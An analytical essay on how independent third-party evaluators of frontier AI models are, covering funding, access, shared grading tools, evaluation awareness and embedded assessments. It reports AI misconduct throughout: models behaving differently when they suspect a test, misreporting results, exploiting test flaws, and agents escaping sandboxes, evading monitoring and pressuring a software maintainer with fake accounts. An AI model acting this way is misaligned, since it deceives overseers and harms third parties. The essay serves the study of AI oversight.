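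Organizations that commission evaluations from Apollo Research generally pay market rates for them. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and work that would misrepresent its results. New projects start at its strictest level of confidentiality, and staff need a reason to share more. The published norms don't include a right to release findings over a client's objection.

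Refusing outcome-based fees removes the most direct incentive to please a client. But an evaluator that wants more work from a client still has some reason to avoid offending it. Intermetrics was in a similar position with the Shuttle office.

Apollo's new business, building tools that monitor AI agents, adds another tie. Apollo plans to sell these tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so some of them could be buying its products while it evaluates their models. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Such directors could resist commercial pressure, but Apollo currently has only one. It will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six.

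Larger firms are entering the market too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to allow embedded assessments by outside evaluators. In their view, developers control the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or merely agree to one. The four researchers work for organizations in the evaluation field, so they have a stake in how it develops, but the terms that METR has disclosed largely support their view.

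### METR

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

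AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. METR spends these on its own research and engineering as well as on evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sensibly counts a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for as long as it lasts, but counts company credits like these only partly, because the company can withdraw them.

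METR's control over its work has varied more than its funding has. Anthropic gave METR nonpublic material for a review of the company's February risk report, under a nondisclosure agreement that required METR to submit the review to Anthropic before publishing it. Anthropic could remove sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication. It did neither, and the critical review came out in May. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared.

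METR obtained better terms for a larger exercise in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the AI agents they used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored the models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them hard to shut down.

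The companies had no right to approve METR's report, but they could remove or anonymize nonpublic information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant. Any company could also have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

METR is unusually candid about how this affected its work. It offered the quiet exit and objected to relatively few redactions partly to preserve good relationships with the companies. It also avoided inviting comparisons between them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering, as was its May review of Anthropic's risk report. This is good evidence that METR publishes criticism, but by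 its own account, depending on the companies' cooperation also affected what it chose to push for.

### Government institutes

Governments fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither depends on a developer for its budget. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute designs and runs its own tests and has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023.

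*Frontier AI Auditing* describes current outside assessment as voluntary and limited to a few developers. A company that dislikes an institute's proposed scope or publication terms for evaluating an unreleased model can usually refuse access or bargain. NASA's analysts also negotiate their plans with projects, but a project covered by the agency's rule can't avoid examination by refusing to negotiate.

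Governments have more control when they test models together. Adan and colleagues studied three published exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In each exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, researchers from Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and became co-authors of the report, but there is no record of them running a model. Kenya's institute was independent of the developers, but it may not have been able to repeat the tests without help from the leading institutes.

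Public funding doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is indifferent to the result either. CAISI (2026) says it works on measurement "in close concert with industry" and will advocate for US interests in the network. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed may find bad test results inconvenient. This is a reason to watch how the institutes report their findings, but it isn't evidence that CAISI has softened any of its own.

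### The developers' case

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping most testing in-house. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they were developed, and that outsiders can complement their work but can't replace it. It adds that few outside organizations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments, and that their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

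The forum thinks outsiders can help in three ways. First, they can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or by checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous level of capability, for example, it makes sense for someone else to rerun those tests. The forum says replication often reveals subtle errors, such as a mistake in the test code or a result that changes when the tester slightly rewords the prompt.

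Outsiders can also test the developer's claims with methods of their own choosing, which the forum calls robustness. Finally, they can supplement the developer's staff with specialist knowledge or extra labor. These uses differ greatly in how independent the outsider is. Confirmation can catch mistakes, but an outsider who accepts the developer's framework may also miss the problems it leaves out. Robustness comes closest to technical independence as the National Research Council defined it. Supplementation could make a test much better without making it more independent, since a biologist hired to write questions for a developer is in effect part of the developer's team.

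The forum wants assessors to have independent judgment but leaves developers to decide when to bring them in and how deeply they should look. It gives good practical reasons for this. Exact replication can be expensive and may require access to trade secrets or to systems the company can't safely share. A model far from any dangerous threshold may not need an elaborate outside assessment.

The forum is right that internal knowledge matters, and the National Research Council wanted experienced checkers for the same reason. But the Council's remedy was to have outside checkers learn the system and work closely with the developers. An evaluator who knows too little about a model needs more time and information, and letting the developer choose the evaluator's questions doesn't solve that problem.

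### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators have tried to define the conditions they need. *AI Evaluator Forum*, from the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, announced the public launch of a network of evaluation organizations and a new standard for independent evaluations. The standard, AEF-1, was published in 2025. The forum's speakers included staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the RAND Corporation.

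AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results. They should control the scope, the methods and how they present their findings.

In return, evaluators have to be open about their methods so readers can judge what a result means. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that the standard covers recusal (taking people with a conflict of interest off a job) and pay that depends on the outcome.

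AEF-1 has a lot in common with the older definition of managerial independence. METR's review of the February risk report partly meets AEF-1's rules on scope and presentation. METR chose its criticisms freely, but Anthropic had a general veto. Although Anthropic never used it, that veto is hard to reconcile with METR having control over how to present its findings.

The standard's financial safeguards are weaker. Banning outcome-based pay doesn't stop a developer from paying for the entire evaluation or choosing a different evaluator next time. Adan and colleagues also point out that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access. It doesn't guarantee that this access will continue after an unwelcome report. A network of evaluators also can't force a developer to accept any of these conditions.

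Evaluators can avoid negotiations by testing public models without an invitation, but they then risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended legal protection for third-party evaluators because of risks like these. Even with that protection, uninvited testers would see a model only after its release and would not see the internal versions that METR examined in its pilot.

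### Donors, shares and former colleagues

Personal ties that appear in no contract can also weaken independence. AI safety is a small field, and people move between developers, evaluators, funders and government. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, spoke at the launch of the evaluators' forum and is the first named author of its standard. Apollo's first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. People who make such moves may sympathize with a former employer or hold a grievance against it, but they may also bring technical knowledge. Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would leave evaluators with few people who understand how developers train and test their models.

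Shares create a more direct conflict, since their value may depend on a model's success. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. That remedy is harder to apply when the evaluator itself owns the shares. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, discloses in *Our funding* that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It describes them as part of a diversified portfolio, which limits how much it could gain from any one company. Epoch also does paid work for industry and has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements.

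METR has become stricter about donors. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once listed the organization's conflicting incentives in an online post asking for donations. At the time, METR would accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction. It also promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

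Outsiders have to take some of an evaluator's independence on trust. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover things like its relationships with developers, its funding, and access to unreleased models. Companies would share much less with an evaluator that leaked, but this secrecy also makes it harder for readers to check whether an evaluator has become too close to a developer.

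Philanthropic funders of evaluators can also have ties to AI developers. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a recommended grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo, following earlier support in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has publicly disclosed the marriage and her shares in the company. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, whose staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. A trading rule can't do much about marriages and friendships, but a marriage two steps removed from an evaluator doesn't show that anyone influenced a test.

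The best evidence that relationships matter comes from METR's account of its pilot, and it concerns the working relationship between two organizations. METR needed the companies' cooperation for the pilot and will need it again. Strict rules on gifts and shares would not remove that dependence.

### Scoring four arrangements

The table shows how the National Research Council's three kinds of independence apply to one example from each group, and which form of IV&V each example most resembles.

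| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 4.6 | No: employees judged their company's model, mainly through its own survey | No: Anthropic chose the questions and followed up on the more worrying answers | No: Anthropic paid the staff | Embedded, or internal if the assessors had separate managers |
| Apollo Research's paid evaluations | Partly: Apollo is a separate organization but also does joint research with developers | Partly: Apollo can refuse misleading work, but the client controls access | No: the client generally pays | Modified |
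| METR's pilot with four companies | Partly: METR ran its own tests but relied on the companies for facts about their monitoring | Partly: the companies could not veto the report, but could withdraw or redact | Mostly: donors pay, but companies supply free tokens | Classical in its funding, modified in its management |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models | Yes: a separate staff designs and runs the tests | Partly: the institute designs the tests, but companies choose whether to take part | Yes: the government pays | Classical, but with no customer behind it |

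The scores are judgments and could change under a different contract. If the METR row described the review of Anthropic's February report, its managerial score would be lower because of the veto, even with the same funding. Funding is therefore not a reliable indicator of who controls an evaluation. METR and the British institute have done more than Apollo to separate their budgets from the developers, but all three need a developer's permission to examine a model before its release.

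The four older forms all assume a customer, so none of them fits well. NASA orders a spacecraft, can use the contract to guarantee its checkers access, and decides whether to accept the result. A frontier developer builds a model for itself and decides when it is ready. An outside evaluator therefore can't report to a customer who could refuse delivery, and a critical report goes to the developer and, if the terms allow, to the public.

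*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay, makes the more basic objection that current evaluation lets companies carry on until someone else shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. The essay also quotes the UK institute's acknowledgment that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. Making evaluators more independent would not by itself shift the burden of proof to developers. But if developers did have to prove that their models were safe, someone else would have to check the proof, because developers could not credibly check it themselves.

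## What would technical independence require for judging a model's goals?

An outsider who checks a developer's evidence about a model adds little if they repeat the developer's mistakes. Technical independence is meant to prevent this by requiring separate people, ideas and tools. Evaluators of frontier models can usually supply the people, but separate ideas and tools are much harder to get.

A model's goals are the results it tends to work toward across many situations. They come from training rather than from code that a programmer writes. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. No engineer can look up a goal in the weights, so evaluators have to infer goals from what the model does, the reasoning it writes down, or measurements of the network while it runs.

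### People who did not build the model

Hiring evaluators who did not train the model is easy, but their earlier work can still influence it because frontier models learn from enormous amounts of text, which can include papers about AI testing. The blog post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo Research's evaluation of Muse Spark, a model from Meta. Muse Spark wrote that it might be in a test more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Its reasoning named both Apollo and METR, and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged opportunities to misbehave.

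The model had presumably learned about these organizations from published text. AI evaluators have to worry that their old reports will change how a model behaves, a problem NASA's analysts never had with flight software. Evaluators therefore need to keep some tests private and replace the ones that become well known.

### An independent account of what could go wrong

An evaluator who starts from the developer's list of dangers will probably overlook whatever that list omits, so it is better to write a separate list first and then compare the two.

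Technical independence is harder to achieve for AI than for spacecraft. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers in aerospace and nuclear power can usually specify and limit the ways a system might fail, but not those of a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. A rover's wake-up sequence has a single function, while the same frontier model might write software and negotiate a contract.

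Evaluators can start with a systematic method that Jackson and colleagues review. They list the model's capabilities and knowledge, the tools and permissions it will have, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from each harm to whatever would make it possible.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. An evaluator could start with a possible harm, such as the agent stealing customer data, and work backward to the conditions that would allow it. The agent would need a password, some reason to use it, and a monitoring system that failed to detect the theft. The evaluator could design a test for each condition. A developer that had tested only whether the model was honest in conversation would not have covered any of them.

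No evaluator's list of dangers is ever complete, and two teams that have read the same papers may produce similar lists. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, also treat validating a model of AI risk as an unsolved problem. An evaluator's list is therefore less reliable than a NASA hazard analysis, even if the evaluator works as hard as the NASA team.

### The missing specification

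The closest thing evaluators have to NASA's written requirements is a document in which the developer describes how it wants the model to behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model specification.

Parts of these documents are specific enough to verify. For instance, in its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An evaluator can give Claude the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results.

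An evaluator who goes no further has verified the model without validating it. The developer wrote the document and may have left something out or put its own interests ahead of other people's. If the document tells a model to follow its business customers' instructions and protect their secrets, the model could comply perfectly and pass every test based on the document while helping a customer hide a dangerous defect from the public. Mars Polar Lander's software had a similar problem, because its requirements did not mention the false signal that probably destroyed the lander.

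Validation also has to distinguish between goals that could explain the same behavior. Suppose an agent finds a password it has no permission to use and leaves it alone. An evaluator who wants to know why can change the situation so that different explanations predict different results.

| Possible explanation | What the evaluator changes | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model respects limits on its access | Makes the password more useful and removes signs of a test | It still leaves the password alone |
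| The model treated the situation as a test | Removes signs of a test | It sometimes uses the password |
| The model did not need the password | Gives it a task it cannot finish otherwise | It sometimes uses the password |

If the model leaves the password alone every time, the first explanation becomes more likely. But the evaluator has tried only a few situations and may not have removed every sign that it was a test. NASA's analysts face a milder version of this problem because they can read the code.

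### Tools that evaluators share with developers

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluations have tested a model through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. Evaluators have to trust that the model they are testing has the settings the developer described, and the model may change before release.

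A second shared tool is the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators of capabilities to run at least one baseline test in Codex, the company's own harness. The request is reasonable because a poor setup can hide what a model can do. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

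If evaluators use only OpenAI's Codex harness, any fault in it could affect their results as well as OpenAI's. They could test the harness before relying on it, as the National Research Council recommended for shared compilers, or repeat some of the work in a second harness. The right choice is less clear for goals than for capabilities. OpenAI left open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or propensities, and noted that a harness suited to longer tasks may also change a model's unintended behavior.

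Sharing probably does the most damage in grading. A large evaluation can produce far more transcripts than people can read, so evaluators often use an AI model to grade them. If the grader comes from the same developer as the model under test, similar training may have given both the same blind spots. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not query the model involved.

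Human review can correct an automated score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

People can also be wrong when the grader is right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming some transcripts in which a grader had accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. An evaluator can measure a grader's error rate by giving it transcripts with known answers, including some with well-hidden misbehavior. The same test would be useful for human reviewers.

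### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Even teams that share no tools can miss the same problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this for programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same critical program separately, with the versions voting on each answer. The proposal relied on the teams making different mistakes.

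Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for a simplified missile-defense program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Working separately, the students wrote 27 versions, and each had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all the versions on the same million randomly generated inputs.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given each program's failure rate, unrelated failures would have coincided on only about 126 inputs. Programs from different universities failed together too. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same places.

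The experiment shows that separating people is not enough to make their errors unrelated. A second version could still help, since most of the inputs that caused a failure made only one program fail. The experiment used students and one small problem, so its numbers don't carry over to AI evaluation. AI evaluators may have more in common than the students did, because many read the same research and can choose graders from only a few leading developers.

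A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has 100 serious problems and each of two evaluators misses 20 of them. If their errors are unrelated, the second evaluator will miss about 20% of the 20 problems that the first one missed. Both will therefore miss 4 problems, or 4%:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Now suppose they use the same AI grader, and every miss happens because the grader fails to recognize a problem. They will miss the same 20 problems, so the second evaluation will find nothing new. Their reports will match, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for strong confirmation.

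Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. If the shared grader causes 15 of each evaluator's 20 misses and the other errors are unrelated, slightly more than 15 problems will get past both evaluators. Adding more evaluators who use the same grader could never bring that number below 15, but replacing the grader could. If the evaluators deliberately choose methods with different weaknesses, the share of problems they both miss might fall below 4%.

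### What different kinds of access can establish

The access evaluators need depends on the claim they are assessing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to study it. The levels are meant for testing dangerous capabilities, but much of the scheme is also useful for studying goals.

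- Access Level 1 is "black-box" access. Evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers and written reasoning. They can also query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various points in its training, and a version without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They receive basic information about the training data and safeguards, and have at least 20 business days.
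- Access Level 2 is "grey-box" access. It adds the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, and fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses. The developer also explains its own test methods in detail.
- Access Level 3 is "white-box" access. It adds full access to the network's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a request. Evaluators also see a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports, and have more than 20 business days.

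The table applies these levels to four claims an evaluator might want to make about a model's goals.

| Claim | Most useful evidence | Lowest level | How the evaluator could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaved well in these situations | Outputs | 1 | It may behave differently in real use |
| It behaved well because it suspected a test | Written reasoning | 1 | The reasoning may leave out the real cause |
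| Safety training removed a bad tendency instead of hiding it | Checkpoints, then fine-tuning to see whether the tendency returns | 2 | The tendency may need a trigger that nobody tried |
| The model treated the situation as a test without writing so | Activations | 3 | The evaluator may misinterpret the measurements |

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A developer could train a model, by accident or on purpose, to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. An evaluator who had black-box access and studied all the training data might still never type that phrase. White-box access would make the misbehavior much easier to find.

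The fourth claim in the table has already proved important. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, measurements inside Anthropic's model Mythos showed that it recognized tests and adjusted its behavior, but its written reasoning contained no sign of this. An outside evaluator who saw only the reasoning would have missed it. Yet in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no public record of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Access to written reasoning is more common, and OpenAI has given it to METR and Apollo since GPT-5.

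Apollo and the UK institute also had less than a week each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators mostly have to reuse existing tests rather than build new ones around their own account of what could go wrong. A tight schedule therefore weakens their technical independence even if nobody interferes with their work.

Deeper access also creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists model theft, tampering and stolen login details. Evaluators don't necessarily need a copy of the weights, because the developer can run white-box tests on its own servers and return the measurements. But the evaluators then have to trust the developer's software again. They would have more control if they ran their own analysis programs at the company's offices, and the weights would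 still stay on the company's servers.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, has become very common. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

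Anthropic reported a lower figure for the same model because it measured something narrower. An AI investigator reviewed transcripts of automated tests using measurements from inside the network, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

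An evaluator can't assume how a model will respond to being told that a task is a test. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line made almost no difference with the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on a single task.

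OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

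The two studies may be consistent. The line peralice added both announced a test and named what it measured, and the purpose of the test was what mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. If the studies are consistent, evaluators can't correct their results with a standard adjustment for awareness and have to find out what each model takes the test to be about.

Awareness of being tested also makes good results hard to interpret. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these cases, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with none in a version without the threat. The model may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have held back from doing so because it recognized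 the test.

The UK's AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither tried to do so spontaneously, but AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognized the evaluation. METR raised the same problem as its main concern in a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It rated its agreement as "Uncertain" for the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

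Independence can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. An evaluator with its own staff, money and software could have run peralice's task with the extra line included and reported a cheating rate of 7%. That figure would have been accurate for that test but badly misleading about the same task without the line. A second independent evaluator who also included the line would have confirmed the figure.

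Developers' own automated checks have failed too. In 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, weak monitoring and containment allowed AI agents inside leading companies to evade oversight, escape their isolated environments and reach outside systems. An outside evaluator who relied on the same monitoring records could also have missed this behavior.

Evaluators can improve validity by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and attempts to provoke bad behavior. Outsiders have difficulty making such comparisons because the developer holds most records of real use. Even an evaluator with excellent tools of its own may need the developer's data to find out whether its tests predict how a model behaves in real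 use.

### What a fresh view can add

Outsiders can still notice things developers have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. It is hard to say how much of this came from the employee's independence and how much from three weeks of skilled work, which Anthropic could have paid its own staff to do.

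A security incident in July 2026 shows both the value of a second account of events and the mistakes an independent evaluator can make. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

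The institute and Anthropic investigated the model's behavior separately. The institute had set up the exercise, so it would look better if the model was at fault, while Anthropic would look better if the exercise was to blame. Both published their analyses, so readers can compare them.

The institute's team recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A test of whether the model understood the rule would have missed the problem. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

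They also ran the exercise on models from other developers and found similar results, though the problems were especially pronounced in Mythos 5. An outside evaluator who works with several companies is well placed to make that comparison. A developer studying only its own model could easily have assumed the behavior was peculiar to that model and looked for the cause in its training.

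## Who should control the scope, timing and publication of AI evaluations?

The biggest weakness in comparing IV&V with AI evaluation is that AI has no acquirer in NASA's role. NASA can refuse a system, send software back or postpone a launch, but a frontier developer can usually start using a model without anyone outside the company having to accept it.

The gap affects scope and timing as well as publication. An acquirer can hold reviews at fixed points in a project, but outside evaluations of AI models have mostly happened just before a public release. By then the model may already be helping with the company's own research, and a model the company never releases may get no outside evaluation.

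### Who could refuse a model?

A company's board of directors could take on this role soonest. It can order managers to stop a release or a training run and can read trade secrets without a new law. Charnock and colleagues, whose paper on embedded assessments came mostly from the research group GovAI, suggest taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They add that this works only if the body is independent enough and can compel action. But directors also want the company to succeed, and a board watching a rival's release faces much the same temptation as an acquirer that has promised a launch date.

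Regulators have more power and less stake in the product. In US meat production, no one may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank supervisor keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues cite these as precedents for stationing evaluators inside AI companies. But these inspectors have the backing of a government agency, and a meat plant must stop slaughtering if its inspector leaves. Evaluators who work under a voluntary agreement have no such backing or power, and laws requiring AI audits are only beginning to take effect.

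A regulator would still differ from an acquirer like NASA. NASA wants the spacecraft to fly, so its own caution can set back its goals. A regulator loses little by blocking a model, which could make it stricter than NASA or too quick to refuse.

Like NASA's IV&V program, government institutes have technical expertise, but they have no equivalent of the rest of NASA with the power to act on their findings. They could do the technical work for a regulator that had that power.

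Large customers come closest to being real acquirers, because they can refuse to buy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with particularly strong requirements in health and defense. It also recommends that governments require frontier companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits. But customers can refuse only what a company offers for sale. They had no say over the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face while in internal testing.

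For models in internal use, then, the realistic choices are the board now and a regulator if legislators create one with enough power. Either would need to receive the findings before it could do much about them.

### The first evaluators inside the companies

METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access like an employee's. The METR employee who ran it found that the monitors missed some activity and could fail to recognize misbehavior. METR thought one weakness would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

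Anthropic fixed one of the gaps less than 24 hours after the evaluator identified it. But METR's public account describes no procedure for cases where the company refuses to fix a gap. The visit was a one-off, with only tentative plans for another.

Few people could read the results at first. According to METR (2026), the evaluator wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May as part of its report on four companies.

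The second embedded assessment came after OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered those tests. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work at its offices to investigate the models' behavior.

The investigators planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clarify questions and fix limitations in drafts of their report. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts when they asked, but they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was still missing. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure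 data.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the public report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators published detailed findings, but their agreement guaranteed only that the public would learn that an investigation had taken place and under what rules.

Both companies decided whether to let evaluators in, and neither was committed to doing it again. Charnock and colleagues warn that under such arrangements developers may invite evaluators mostly when they expect good news. OpenAI plainly didn't expect good news when it let evaluators in after the break-in, but the harm had already happened.

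### The September commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable.

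OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

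At OpenAI, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents for misalignment. On October 22, METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses. The exercise was closer in length and staffing to METR's first visit to Anthropic than to the standing team Amodei had promised.

Both companies have therefore taken some action on their commitments, and Anthropic has done more. But a company can abandon a unilateral commitment without anyone else's agreement.

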